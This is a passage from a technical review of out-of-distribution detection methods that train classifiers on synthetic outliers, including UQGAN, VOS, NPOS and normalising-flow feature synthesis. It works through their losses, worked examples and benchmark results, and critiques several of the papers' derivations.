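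The score may still be useful for detection. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) conclude that evidential methods do not represent a lack of knowledge faithfully, but they also point out that OOD detection needs only relative values. Shen and colleagues also describe these methods as OOD detectors that can work despite poor estimates of uncertainty. This seems right for GEN, where $u$ estimates how likely an input is to have come from the generator rather than from the ID data. It is useful to the extent that the generator's outliers resemble the ones the classifier will meet.

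Defenders have two main replies. The first is to keep the method but claim less for it. The click-model paper accepts the theoretical objection but treats evidential learning as a heuristic, using entropy regularisation and early stopping to prevent collapse. The second is to restore the variation between models that a single network leaves out. Shen and colleagues train several models on resampled versions of the data (a bootstrap) and train one evidential network to reproduce the variation among them. They report better results than existing evidential methods, but their method takes more computation.

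Wang (2026), in *ELVAE*, tested what evidential uncertainty predicts in an autoencoder's latent space. On MNIST, perturbing latent vectors with high uncertainty changed the class of the decoded digit about 1.98 times as often as perturbing those with low uncertainty. This was partly because the uncertain vectors also received larger perturbations. When Wang matched the perturbation sizes, the ratio fell to 1.33. Uncertainty still predicted how easily a perturbation changed the digit, but it did not generally predict the quality of the unperturbed image.

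## Generating outliers for each class separately with a conditional GAN

GEN and WGAN-ENN use every synthetic outlier as a negative example for all K classes. In *UQGAN*, Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann (2022) instead generated what they call out-of-class examples for one class at a time. Each example only has to lie outside the class it was generated for, so one generated for "cat" may look like a dog or show nothing recognisable.

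The main purpose of conditioning the GAN on class was to cover more of the boundary around the data. Vernekar and colleagues had found that a jointly trained GAN covered only part of the boundary around two clusters of points. A generator that receives a class label can surround each cluster with outliers separately, including on the side that faces the other classes.

This rules out the training targets of the earlier methods. If an example generated for "cat" looks like a dog, a reject class would teach the classifier to reject dogs, and the confidence loss would teach it to be unsure about them. The classifier should learn only that the image is not a cat. UQGAN therefore replaces softmax with K separate sigmoid outputs, where $C_k(x)$ estimates the probability that $x$ belongs to class $k$ rather than to anything else. The outputs need not sum to one, so all of them can be low for an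 unfamiliar image.

### Training, step by step

1. Train a conditional autoencoder on the ID images, then freeze it. The encoder and decoder both receive the class label, and training minimises the pixel-wise cross-entropy between each image and its copy. Oberdiek and colleagues chose a plain autoencoder over a variational one because its reconstructions looked better. They used 32 latent coordinates for MNIST and 128 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

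2. Train the critic, as the discriminator of a Wasserstein GAN is called, on latent vectors, or codes. Let $z$ be the code of a real image with label $y$, and $\tilde z$ a code that the generator makes from random numbers and the same label. The critic gives each code a score $D$ and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[D(z|y) - D(\tilde z|y)\bigr] - \lambda_{gp}L_{gp}$$

The gradient penalty $L_{gp}$, with weight 10, keeps the slope of the critic's score close to 1. (The paper prints a plus sign before the penalty, but a critic that maximised it would become as steep as possible.)

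3. Decode $\tilde z$ into an image $\tilde x$, and update the generator to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-D(\tilde z|y) - \lambda_{cl}\log(1-C_y(\tilde x))\bigr] + \lambda_R L_R$$

The critic's score pulls the generated codes towards those of class $y$. The term with weight $\lambda_{cl}$ moves them into regions where the classifier rejects class $y$, and $L_R$ spreads them out.

4. Update the classifier. If the classes are equally common, its loss is

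$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[-\log C_y(x) - \frac{\lambda_{real}}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y}\log(1-C_k(x)) - (1-\lambda_{real})\log(1-C_y(\tilde x))\Bigr]$$

The last three steps alternate. For every generator update, the critic and the classifier each make five updates on the same batch.

Training on a real image of a cat raises the classifier's "cat" output and lowers all the others, while training on an example generated for "cat" lowers only the "cat" output. The weight $\lambda_{real}$ sets the balance between real images of other classes and generated examples in the out-of-class part of the loss. The generated examples have no effect when it is 1 and are the only out-of-class data when it is 0.

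For classes of unequal size, the paper multiplies each term in the sum by the frequency of the image's own class divided by that of class $k$. This ratio appears to be inverted. If class 1 makes up 80% of the data and class 2 makes up 20%, then for the "class 2" output, the in-class images have a total weight of 0.2 and the others have 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The inverse ratio, which the paper's proof uses, gives the others a weight of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, equal to that of the in-class images. The error makes little difference to the published results because the ID classes were about equal in size.

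### Where the generated codes settle

A Wasserstein critic's score can keep falling with distance from the data, so the critic can pull distant samples back towards the data, which the ideal discriminator of an ordinary GAN cannot do. In an idealised case, the score falls by 1 for each unit of latent distance from the class.

Suppose the classifier's logit for the class falls by 2 over the same unit. Moving outwards then raises the generator's loss by 1 per unit through the critic and lowers it by $2\lambda_{cl}C_y(\tilde x)$ per unit through the classifier. The two effects balance where $C_y(\tilde x) = 1/(2\lambda_{cl})$. This is 0.25 for MNIST, where $\lambda_{cl}=2$, and 0.125 for CIFAR-10, where $\lambda_{cl}=4$.

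As in the joint training of Lee and colleagues, the generator moves towards examples that the classifier already handles fairly well. The classifier's correction to its logit is proportional to $C_y(\tilde x)$, so in this example doubling $\lambda_{cl}$ halves the correction from each sample. But the balance point moves inwards as the classifier improves, because the in-class probability drops to 0.25 closer to the class. Real images of the class eventually stop this movement, because they keep the classifier's output high where they are common.

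### Spreading the codes by angle

A generator could satisfy both the critic and the classifier with codes on one side of a class. The regulariser $L_R$ discourages this. For a real code $z$, it takes the directions from $z$ to the codes generated for the same class and measures the angle $\alpha_{ij}$ between each pair, in radians. The loss for $N$ generated codes is

$$\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}-\log\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\pi}$$

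and training averages this over real codes and classes. A pair in opposite directions adds nothing, a pair at right angles adds 0.69, and a pair 5° apart adds 3.58.

The logarithm in the loss penalises codes that lie close together. Four codes in a plane, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° around the real code, have an average pairwise angle of 120°. Four codes in two tight groups, at 0°, 5°, 180° and 185°, have the same average, so maximising the plain average would not spread out the codes within each group. With the logarithm, the loss is 0.46 for the even arrangement and 1.20 for the two groups.

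Because $L_R$ depends only on angles, it doesn't change with the scale of the latent space. Oberdiek and colleagues see this as one reason it worked better than regularisers based on Euclidean or other distances. However, $L_R$ doesn't keep the codes near the class.

In a latent space with many dimensions, the regulariser $L_R$ may even work mainly by pushing the generated codes outward. If generated and real codes behave like independent draws from the same round Gaussian in 128 dimensions, two generated codes are about 60° apart as seen from a real one. They can't spread much further at that radius, but moving them twice as far from the centre widens the angle to about 78° and lowers the loss.

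### Class probabilities and two uncertainty scores

The classifier's training gives each class the same total weight as all the others together, although the class makes up only $1/K$ of the data. UQGAN corrects for this after training:

$$\tilde C_k = \frac{C_k}{C_k + (K-1)(1-C_k)}$$

With ten classes, an output of 0.9 becomes 0.5. With two classes the outputs stay the same. If $\pi_k$ is the frequency of class $k$ in the training set, the class probabilities and the ID score are

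$$\hat p_k = \frac{\tilde C_k\,\pi_k}{\sum_j \tilde C_j\,\pi_j}, \qquad I(x) = \sum_k \hat p_k\,\tilde C_k$$

The ID score is a weighted mean of the corrected outputs that gives likelier classes more weight. UQGAN uses $1 - I(x)$ to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge. It uses the entropy of $\hat p$ to measure aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even with unlimited data because the classes overlap.

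With two equally common classes, three pairs of outputs give these results (entropy in bits, so the maximum is 1):

| Outputs | Class probabilities | ID score | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.9, 0.2) | (0.82, 0.18) | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| (0.05, 0.1) | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.08 | 0.92 |

An input with outputs (0.9, 0.2) is probably in-distribution and probably belongs to class 1. An input with outputs (0.9, 0.9) also appears in-distribution, but it fits both classes well, so the outputs don't show which class it belongs to. An input with outputs (0.05, 0.1) fits neither class. Class 2 gets a probability of 0.67 only because the formula makes the two probabilities sum to one, so a system should ignore that figure and reject the input.

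Outputs of (0.9, 0) also give an ID score of 0.9, so, oddly, weak support for a second class lowers the score and strong support raises it again.

### What the theorem covers

Oberdiek and colleagues prove that $\hat p$ converges to the true class probabilities as the training set grows. The proof assumes that the network can represent those probabilities, that training finds the minimum of the loss, and that all the data are real. They acknowledge that training on generated examples violates the last assumption and rely on experiments to show that this does no harm.

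The theorem also offers no support for the ID score. With two equally common classes and only real data, the ideal outputs are

$$C_1 = \frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2}, \qquad C_2 = \frac{p_2}{p_1+p_2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the densities of the classes at $x$. These always sum to one, which none of the three pairs in the table does. The ID score becomes $\hat p_1^2 + \hat p_2^2$, a measure of ambiguity alone. It is 1 for a clear image and 0.5 for an evenly ambiguous one, and it doesn't depend on how rare the image is. UQGAN's ability to detect OOD inputs must therefore come from the generated examples or from the way a finite network generalises.

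The same calculation works with the generated examples included. Write $g_k$ for the density of examples generated for class $k$. For equally common classes, the classifier's loss is lowest when

$$\tilde C_k = \frac{p_k}{p_k + \lambda_{real}\sum_{j\neq k}p_j + (K-1)(1-\lambda_{real})\,g_k}$$

Even where there are no generated examples, this differs from the theorem's result unless $\lambda_{real}=1$. The table shows the effect for two classes and $g_k=0$. The middle columns are for an input with true class probabilities (0.9, 0.1), and the last column is for an input equally likely to belong to either class.

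| $\lambda_{real}$ | Ideal outputs | Estimated probability of class 1 | ID score of an evenly ambiguous input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | (0.94, 0.16) | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | (0.99, 0.53) | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 0 | (1.00, 1.00) | 0.50 | 1.00 |

So $\lambda_{real}$ controls a trade-off between the quality of the class probabilities and the quality of the ID score. At 1, the probabilities are right, but an ambiguous ID image scores like an outlier. At 0, the ambiguous image correctly scores as ID, but the classifier no longer distinguishes the classes where they overlap.

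The main experiments set $\lambda_{real}$ to 0.6. Outputs of (0.9, 0.9) require $\lambda_{real}$ to be at most 0.11, so they cannot occur in the ideal case. A trained network might still produce them, but UQGAN separates ambiguity from unfamiliarity less cleanly than the worked example suggests. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly notes that a single yes-or-no output of 0.5 can reflect either overlapping classes or a lack of data. UQGAN can often distinguish the two by comparing all K outputs and the entropy, but its test of OOD detection uses only the ID score.

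Because each class has its own $g_k$, generated examples can change which class has the highest output even in the ideal case, unlike the outliers in the confidence loss. For example, two classes might have densities of 0.6 and 0.4 at some input, with $\lambda_{real}=0.6$ and examples generated only for class 1, with a density of 0.9. The outputs are then 0.50 and 0.53, so the classifier picks class 2 although class 1 is more likely. This could happen near the edge of a class, where its real images are rare and the generator puts many of its samples.

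In practice, the classifier trained with generated examples was more accurate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than the same kind of classifier trained without them. The ideal calculation assumes unlimited data. With a finite training set, the extra examples may improve accuracy through regularisation more than they reduce it by shifting the boundaries.

### Toy experiments in two dimensions

Unlike Lee and colleagues' toy tests, UQGAN's did not rely on a classifier already trained on other outliers. On two slightly overlapping Gaussian classes, the generated points surrounded each class, and some points generated for one class fell inside the other, as intended. Where the classes overlapped, entropy was high and the OOD score was low. With $\lambda_{real}=0.6$, the ideal OOD score at a point where both densities are equal would still be at least 0.37, so "low" probably means low compared with the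 empty space around the data.

Oberdiek and colleagues also used the two-moons dataset, which consists of two interlocking half-circles, one per class. When the classes were cleanly separated, some generated points fell in the gap and the classifier treated the decision boundary as OOD, which is reasonable because no training data lie there. With noisier data, the classes met, and the OOD score at the boundary fell while the entropy there rose.

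The last toy problem was a 3 × 3 grid of Gaussian clusters. In one version, each cluster was its own class. In the other, the nine clusters were grouped into three classes, so each class was in separate pieces. In both versions, the OOD score was high away from the data and the entropy was high between classes. A class in several pieces is a harder test of coverage than Vernekar and colleagues' two clusters, but the evidence is again only plots, with no measure of how much of each boundary the samples covered.

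The plots show one side effect, which is high entropy far from the data. All the outputs there are close to zero, and a small constant that prevents division by zero sets a common floor for them, so the class probabilities are equal. Oberdiek and colleagues call this a numerical issue and advise checking the OOD score first, then using the entropy only for inputs that pass. High entropy far from the data may still be sensible. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that where a model's epistemic uncertainty is high, it is usually unclear whether the classes overlap, and averaging over the possibilities can give a high estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

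### The parameter study

The study varied one setting at a time on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the first five classes of each as ID data. Detection was best with a $\lambda_{real}$ of 0.5 to 0.6 and much worse at 0 and 1. This fits the trade-off in the ideal case. The poor result at 1 also suggests that the generated examples helped, because the classifier received none at that setting.

The best values of $\lambda_{cl}$ were 2 for MNIST and 4 for CIFAR-10. Higher values tended to raise accuracy slightly but greatly worsened the other measures, possibly because, as in the balance calculation, the samples end up where the classifier has little left to learn.

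The angle regulariser clearly helped on MNIST, where results were comparatively bad without it and best at a weight of 32. Its effect on CIFAR-10 was less clear, and the best weight was between 1 and 2. The researchers attribute this to CIFAR-10's larger latent space, but that can't be the whole explanation, since they also used a weight of 32 for TinyImageNet, whose latent space had 128 dimensions, as CIFAR-10's did.

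A latent space with 32 dimensions worked best for MNIST, and one with 128 worked best for CIFAR-10. Adding more dimensions barely improved the decoded images. The generator's size had little or no influence on the classifier.

The researchers conclude that the method is generally stable across settings. But they compared settings using ID validation images and the same OOD datasets as in the main tests, and the final settings match the best values from that comparison. Lee and colleagues' tuning had the same weakness. The choice of training checkpoint avoided this problem because it depended only on ID validation accuracy.

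Another test varied the number of TinyImageNet classes used as ID data. OOD detection improved with more classes, which the researchers attribute partly to the autoencoder having more training images. The test set also changed, because the remaining classes served as near-OOD data. These classes made up about 10% of the OOD images with 100 ID classes and about 5% with 150, so the task probably became easier.

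### Separating mistakes from unfamiliar images

If the two scores work as intended, a system should be able to use them to distinguish correct predictions, mistakes on ID images, and OOD images. Oberdiek and colleagues tested this with five CIFAR-10 classes as ID data. They trained gradient boosting, an ensemble of small decision trees, on validation data to sort inputs into these three groups using only the uncertainty scores. The table gives the percentage of each group sorted correctly. MC-dropout averages 50 predictions, each made with a random half of the network switched off.

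| Method | Correct predictions | Mistakes | OOD images | Mean of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UQGAN | 77.0 | 40.9 | 66.1 | 61.3 |
| UQGAN with MC-dropout | 77.2 | 41.9 | 70.4 | 63.1 |
| GEN, entropy only | 70.5 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 63.2 |
| Joint GAN of Lee and colleagues | 64.7 | 39.8 | 45.6 | 50.0 |

UQGAN was better than GEN at recognising correct predictions and OOD images, but much worse at recognising mistakes. Averaged over the three groups, its two scores were no better than GEN's single score. When the trees also received the class probabilities, UQGAN with MC-dropout averaged 69.9%, clearly above GEN's 65.0%. The tests therefore support the claim of better OOD detection more strongly than the claim that two separate scores make errors easier to identify.

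### Adversarial inputs and other limits

UQGAN offers no specific protection against adversarial inputs. The researchers explain that training in latent space removes adversarial directions from the generated examples. For each class, the decoder's outputs vary in at most 128 dimensions. An attacker can change a CIFAR-10 image in thousands of other directions, which the generated examples don't cover.

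As with GEN, the classifier could also learn to reject blur or other marks of the decoder instead of unfamiliar content, because every decoded image it is trained on is an out-of-class example. This could be tested by passing real test images through the autoencoder and checking whether the classifier accepts the originals but rejects the copies.

The basic version also leaves out uncertainty about the network's own weights, so the researchers added the MC-dropout variant. They warn that the method cannot guarantee its uncertainty estimates and that nobody should rely on them alone.

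*Explaining an image classifier with a generative model conditioned by uncertainty* (Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2024) cites UQGAN but uses a related generator to explain a fixed classifier. Its GAN takes the desired confidence as an input and generates images on which the classifier should have that confidence, so that people can inspect what makes an image hard to classify. The requested and actual confidences roughly agreed on two-dimensional data but differed widely on MNIST digits with added blur and noise, particularly at low values. The method doesn't distinguish ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones, so its samples would need sorting before they could be used as outliers in training.

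## Sampling outliers in the classifier's own feature space

UQGAN's generator produces codes in an autoencoder's latent space, and a decoder turns them into images for the classifier. A classifier's late layers turn each image into a short vector of features, so one can skip the decoder by sampling unusual feature vectors and passing them straight to the last layer. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (*VOS*; Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) draws these vectors from Gaussian distributions fitted to the features of real images.

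### What feature vectors gain and lose

A WideResNet-40, one of the classifiers that Du and colleagues tested, reduces the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image to 128 features. A distribution over 128 features is easier to estimate than one over all the pixels, and sampling from it doesn't require tuning a GAN. Sampling features also avoids a risk in GEN and UQGAN, where the classifier might learn to reject blur or other artifacts of the decoder.

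Sampling outliers in feature space also suits object detection, the main application of VOS. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and classifies each object. A street scene can contain a familiar car and an unfamiliar moose, so it makes little sense to label the whole image ID or OOD. Each box has its own feature vector, and VOS samples outliers in the space of these vectors.

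The drawback of sampling in feature space is that the earlier layers never process an unfamiliar input. If $h(x)$ is the feature vector of an input $x$ and $W$ is the last layer's weight matrix, the logits are $W^T h(x)$. The logits of a sampled vector $v$ are $W^T v$, which doesn't involve the earlier layers, so a penalty on $v$ can't train them to extract different features. If they give a photograph of a carpet almost the same features as a photograph of a cat, no last layer can tell the two apart. Du's dissertation, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), presents VOS and then a method that decodes sampled embeddings into images, which every layer can process.

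### The VOS training loop

VOS trains the network in the ordinary way for the first two thirds of training. After that, each iteration has four steps:

1. Run a batch of labelled images through the network and add each object's feature vector to a queue for its class, dropping the oldest vectors. For PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, each queue holds 1,000 vectors.

2. Fit a Gaussian to each class, with its own mean but a covariance shared by all classes:

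$$\hat\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} h(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_k)(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_k)^T$$

3. For each class, draw 10,000 vectors from its Gaussian and keep the one with the lowest density.

4. Pass these outliers through the last layer, and update the network on its usual loss plus 0.1 times a loss that separates the outliers from the real features.

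The generator in VOS is a set of Gaussians fitted to the classifier's features, not a trained network. It has no weights or loss of its own, so it cannot collapse onto a few samples or fall into a cycle with a discriminator. It still adapts to the classifier, because the Gaussians change as the features do.

The classes share a covariance matrix partly because each class has too few stored vectors for its own. The object detector's features have 1,024 dimensions, but each class's queue holds only 1,000 vectors, which span at most 999 dimensions after their mean is subtracted. A covariance matrix computed from one class would therefore have no inverse, and the density would be undefined. Pooling the 20 queues gives 20,000 vectors.

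The late start matters because features that don't yet separate the classes are a poor basis for class Gaussians. AUROC was 78.6% when Du and colleagues switched on the outlier loss after 2,000 of the 18,000 iterations, and 83.4% when they waited until 12,000.

### Energy

The outlier loss in VOS acts on the energy of an input, which is

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

Large logits give a low energy. Unlike the softmax confidence, energy depends on the overall level of the logits as well as their differences:

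| Logits | Confidence | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (12, 11, 10) | 0.67 | −12.41 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 | −2.41 |
| (−3, −4, −5) | 0.67 | 2.59 |

Du and colleagues motivate the choice by relating energy to $\log p_{in}(x)$ through an unknown factor. Ordinary training doesn't establish that relation. Adding the same number to all the logits at some input leaves the class probabilities and the cross-entropy unchanged but shifts the energy by that number. An extra loss is needed to make energy low on ID data and high elsewhere, and VOS uses

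$$L = \mathbb{E}_{v}\bigl[-\log\sigma(\phi(E(v)))\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{in}\bigl[-\log\sigma(-\phi(E(x)))\bigr]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, as in GEN's loss, and $\phi$ is a small network that turns the energy into a single logit. The estimated probability that an input is ID is $\sigma(-\phi(E(x)))$, which also serves as the detection score after training. (For object detection, the energy gives each class a learned weight to allow for unequal class sizes.)

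Suppose $\phi(E) = E + 5$. A real feature with energy −10 gets an ID probability of 0.993 and adds 0.007 to the loss. An outlier with energy −8 gets an ID probability of 0.95 and adds 3.05, so training pushes its energy up. The derivative of the energy with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $-P(k|x)$, so a gradient step that raises the energy lowers every logit, and lowers the logit of the most probable class the most. The confidence loss also lowers the top logit, but it raises the logits of improbable classes.

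### Where the least likely draws lie

In two dimensions, the least likely of 10,000 draws from a standard Gaussian lies about 4.3 from the mean, much farther out than most of the others. In many dimensions, the least likely draw is not far outside the rest, because the squared distance from the mean is a sum of one squared value per dimension, and in a long sum the high and low values largely cancel out. Nearly all the draws therefore lie in a thin shell around the mean. The table gives the median distance and the distance that one draw in 10,000 exceeds.

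| Dimensions | Median distance | Exceeded by one draw in 10,000 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 128 | 11.3 | 14.0 | 1.24 |
| 512 | 22.6 | 25.3 | 1.12 |
| 1,024 | 32.0 | 34.7 | 1.08 |

These figures hold for any Gaussian if one measures distance in units of its spread in each direction. In 512 dimensions the outliers lie only just outside the data's shell. That could be an advantage, because Lee and colleagues and Vernekar and colleagues took care to place outliers close to the data. The distances of ordinary draws from the mean have a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so a detector measuring that distance could still separate the outliers almost perfectly.

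But VOS reduces each vector to K logits and then to one energy, instead of measuring that distance. An outlier lies in a random direction from the class mean, so its logits vary around the mean's logits as a real feature's do, only 12% more widely in 512 dimensions. If the features really followed the fitted Gaussians, the energies of outliers and real features would overlap almost completely.

Under the Gaussian assumption, the average energy of the outliers would be equal to or slightly lower than the average for real features, although the loss is meant to make it higher. The logits are linear in $v$, so if a step away from the class mean raises the energy, the opposite step lowers it by at least as much. For example, suppose a vector at the class mean has logits (10, 0), and moving one way or the other along some direction changes the top logit by 3. The energies on the two sides are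 about −7 and −13, which average −10, the energy at the mean. Because a Gaussian is symmetric, the average energy of the outliers can never exceed the energy at the class mean.

VOS must therefore get its benefit from something this idealised picture leaves out. Real features aren't Gaussian; those from a ReLU layer, for instance, are never negative. A shared covariance is also too wide for some classes and too narrow for others. The half of the loss computed on real images also changes the features themselves. Any of these could be the source of the benefit, in which case the usual explanation, that VOS draws a tight boundary around each class using points just outside it, is at best incomplete.

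### Detection results for VOS

Du and colleagues trained object detectors on PASCAL VOC and on BDD-100k, a set of driving scenes. They used MS-COCO photographs of everyday scenes as OOD data, after checking that none showed a trained class. They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on six OOD datasets of textures, house numbers and scenes. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, averaged over the six datasets for CIFAR-10.

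| ID data and network | Ordinary confidence | Energy, no outliers | Joint GAN | VOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PASCAL VOC, ResNet-50 | 71.0 | 56.9 | 60.9 | 47.5 |
| BDD-100k, ResNet-50 | 80.9 | 60.1 | 57.0 | 44.3 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40 | 51.1 | 33.0 | 37.3 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-101 | 48.7 | 27.4 | 83.7 | 22.5 |

VOS beat the joint GAN of Lee and colleagues in every comparison. In all four rows, however, switching from confidence to energy on an ordinary network lowered FPR95 more than adding VOS training then did. VOS's lead over the best competitor was also sometimes small. On BDD-100k, VOS accepted 44.3% of the OOD objects, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points over three runs, while the contrastive method CSI accepted 47.1%. The CIFAR-10 tests use mainly far-OOD data and leave out CIFAR-100.

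On PASCAL VOC, the energy score had an AUROC of 83.7% without outliers. Training with Gaussian noise in feature space, unrelated to the classes, raised it to 86.0%, and VOS, which fits Gaussians to the features, raised it to 88.7%. The noise therefore gave about half of the gain without a density estimate. Using real features with added noise as outliers gave only 68.0%, probably because many of them were still typical of the data.

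Another experiment varied how many of the 10,000 draws VOS keeps for each class. Keeping ten instead of one lowered AUROC from 83.4% to 74.3% on photographs with speckle noise. Du and colleagues treat this number as a threshold on likelihood, but in 1,024 dimensions the tenth least likely draw lies about 34.2 from the mean and the least likely about 34.7. Such a small difference is unlikely to explain a nine-point drop, but the larger number of outliers might. Chance may also have contributed, because FPR95 rose and fell irregularly as VOS kept more draws.

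The loss mattered at least as much as the sampler. With the same outliers, using the energy loss instead of a reject class lowered FPR95 from 65.3% to 47.5% on PASCAL VOC and from 53.0% to 44.3% on BDD-100k.

### Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis

Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, dropped the assumption that each class is Gaussian. Their method, NPOS, starts from real features in sparse regions and adds noise to them:

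1. Scale the stored features to length 1 and find each one's distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A large distance indicates a sparse region.
2. In each class, take the features with the largest distances as boundary features.
3. Make several candidates from each boundary feature by adding Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate.
4. Keep the candidate that is furthest from its own $k$-th nearest real feature.

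If four features lie at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on a line and $k = 1$, the distances to their nearest neighbors are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, so the boundary feature is the one at 0.9. On CIFAR-10, NPOS selects 200 of the 600 stored features in each class, or a third of them, as boundary features.

NPOS makes no assumption about the shape of a class, but it requires a choice of noise variance $\sigma^2$. In $d$ dimensions, the noise has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt d$ and is almost at right angles to any given direction. So if a boundary feature is 0.5 from its neighbour, a candidate made from it is about $\sqrt{0.25 + \sigma^2 d}$ from that neighbour. With $d = 512$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.0001$, this distance is 0.55, barely more than that of the boundary feature itself. With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the value Tao and colleagues used when training from scratch, it is 7.2.

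Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so outliers at a distance of 7.2 would be trivially easy to tell from the training data. However, the paper scales features to length 1 only when measuring distances, and its formula centres the noise on the unscaled feature, so the size of the noise relative to the features is unclear. *OVOR* (2024), which uses NPOS to help a classifier learn new classes over time, warns that NPOS can also fail in the opposite way, by generating samples that lie within the training data.

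NPOS also uses a different loss from VOS. A small network $\phi$ learns to separate outliers from real features using the whole feature vector rather than K logits. The classification loss pulls each feature towards a prototype vector for its class, which makes the classes compact. At test time NPOS discards $\phi$ and uses the softmax confidence computed from the similarities to the prototypes. The outliers can therefore affect detection only indirectly, by training $\phi$, whose gradient on real images then changes those images' features.

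Tao and colleagues tested NPOS mainly by fine-tuning CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with captions, on 100 ImageNet classes. They averaged FPR95 over four OOD datasets of plants, two kinds of scene and textures. To separate the sampler from the classification loss, they also ran VOS with their own loss and NPOS with ordinary cross-entropy:

| Classification loss | VOS outliers | NPOS outliers |
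| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 19.2 | 17.9 |
| Loss that makes classes compact | 15.1 | 5.8 |

With ordinary cross-entropy, NPOS was only about one point better than VOS, and the nearest-neighbour detector without outliers also reached 17.9%. NPOS has a large advantage only when the classes are compact. That makes sense for a method that looks for the edges of clusters, but it means one shouldn't credit better sampling with the whole drop from 19.2% to 5.8%.

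The advantage shrank with the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes. NPOS averaged 37.9%, compared with 41.3% for VOS with the compact-class loss, and the two had almost the same AUROC (91.2%). NPOS was better on plants and textures but about seven points worse on both scene datasets.

Networks trained from scratch showed larger differences. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, FPR95 was 10.2% for NPOS and 27.9% for VOS. With CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 was 40.8% for NPOS and 68.2% for VOS, but NPOS did much worse than VOS on the scenes of Places365, where it accepted 80.4% of the images as ID and VOS accepted 30.0%.

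### A normalising flow as the generator

VOS checks that an outlier is unlikely for the class that produced it, but doesn't check the other classes. Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues point out in *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* (2023) that a vector unlikely for one class may be likely for another. This could easily happen in two dimensions, where an outlier for one class can land on the centre of another if the two classes are 4.3 apart.

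In a high-dimensional space, a random step away from one class rarely leads towards another. If two Gaussian classes in 512 dimensions share a covariance and their means are a Mahalanobis distance of 4 apart, about 3.7% of the VOS outliers for one class are more likely under the other, compared with 2.3% of its real features. Outliers that land in another class should therefore be a serious problem only for classes that the network already confuses.

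Kumar and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with a single density for all the classes, learned by a neural network. A normalising flow is an invertible network $f$ that maps a feature vector $l$ to a latent vector $z = f(l)$ of the same size. Training makes $z$ follow a standard normal distribution $p_z$ by maximising

$$\log p(l) = \log p_z(f(l)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial l}\right|$$

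The determinant accounts for how much the map stretches or compresses space. In one dimension, $f(l) = l/2$ gives $l = 4$ a density of $p_z(2) \times 1/2$, or about 0.027. Since the flow is invertible, it can also generate features by drawing $z$ from the normal distribution and computing $f^{-1}(z)$. The same formula then gives the density of the generated feature, which a GAN cannot compute.

In each iteration, the method draws 200 vectors and keeps the least likely as the outlier. It then trains the detector and the flow jointly on an energy loss like the one in VOS. Kumar and colleagues describe this loss as adversarial to the flow's likelihood objective, since it pushes the samples away from the real features. The loss also rewards the flow for producing outliers that are easy to separate, a weakness shared with the joint GAN.

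A flow could help because its samples needn't be symmetric around any class mean, so a linear last layer can give them a higher average energy than the real features. The paper doesn't discuss this explanation.

The next table gives FPR95 in per cent for a detector trained on PASCAL VOC. For the middle row, Kumar and colleagues added a check to VOS that rejects any outlier more likely under another class.

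| Method | MS-COCO | OpenImages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VOS | 48.2 | 52.7 |
| VOS with the cross-class check | 45.6 | 48.0 |
| Normalising flow | 44.2 | 45.1 |

The check recovers more than 60% of the flow's gain on both datasets, so most of the improvement doesn't require a learned generator. It also suggests that the detector's classes overlap much more than well-separated Gaussians would. These VOS figures differ from the published ones, which Kumar and colleagues use in their main comparison. Against the published VOS score of 48.3% on OpenImages, the flow's lead is about three points instead of nearly eight.

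Drawing more candidates improved detection up to a point and then made it worse. Kumar and colleagues think this happens because the least likely vector ends up too far from the boundary. For a standard Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions, the effect would be tiny, since increasing the draws from 200 to 10,000 moves the least likely vector's distance from the mean from about 33.8 to 34.7. But the flow's density also depends on the determinant of its Jacobian and may have a much longer tail.

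They also tried moving every outlier to the boundary by lowering its likelihood step by step until the outliers' average likelihood matched that of the least likely real feature. This worked less well than keeping unlikely draws at a range of distances, which counts against the idea that outliers only need to lie close to the data. The loss again had a larger effect than the sampler. With the flow's outliers, FPR95 was 52.8% when the loss pushed class probabilities towards uniform and 44.2% with the energy loss.

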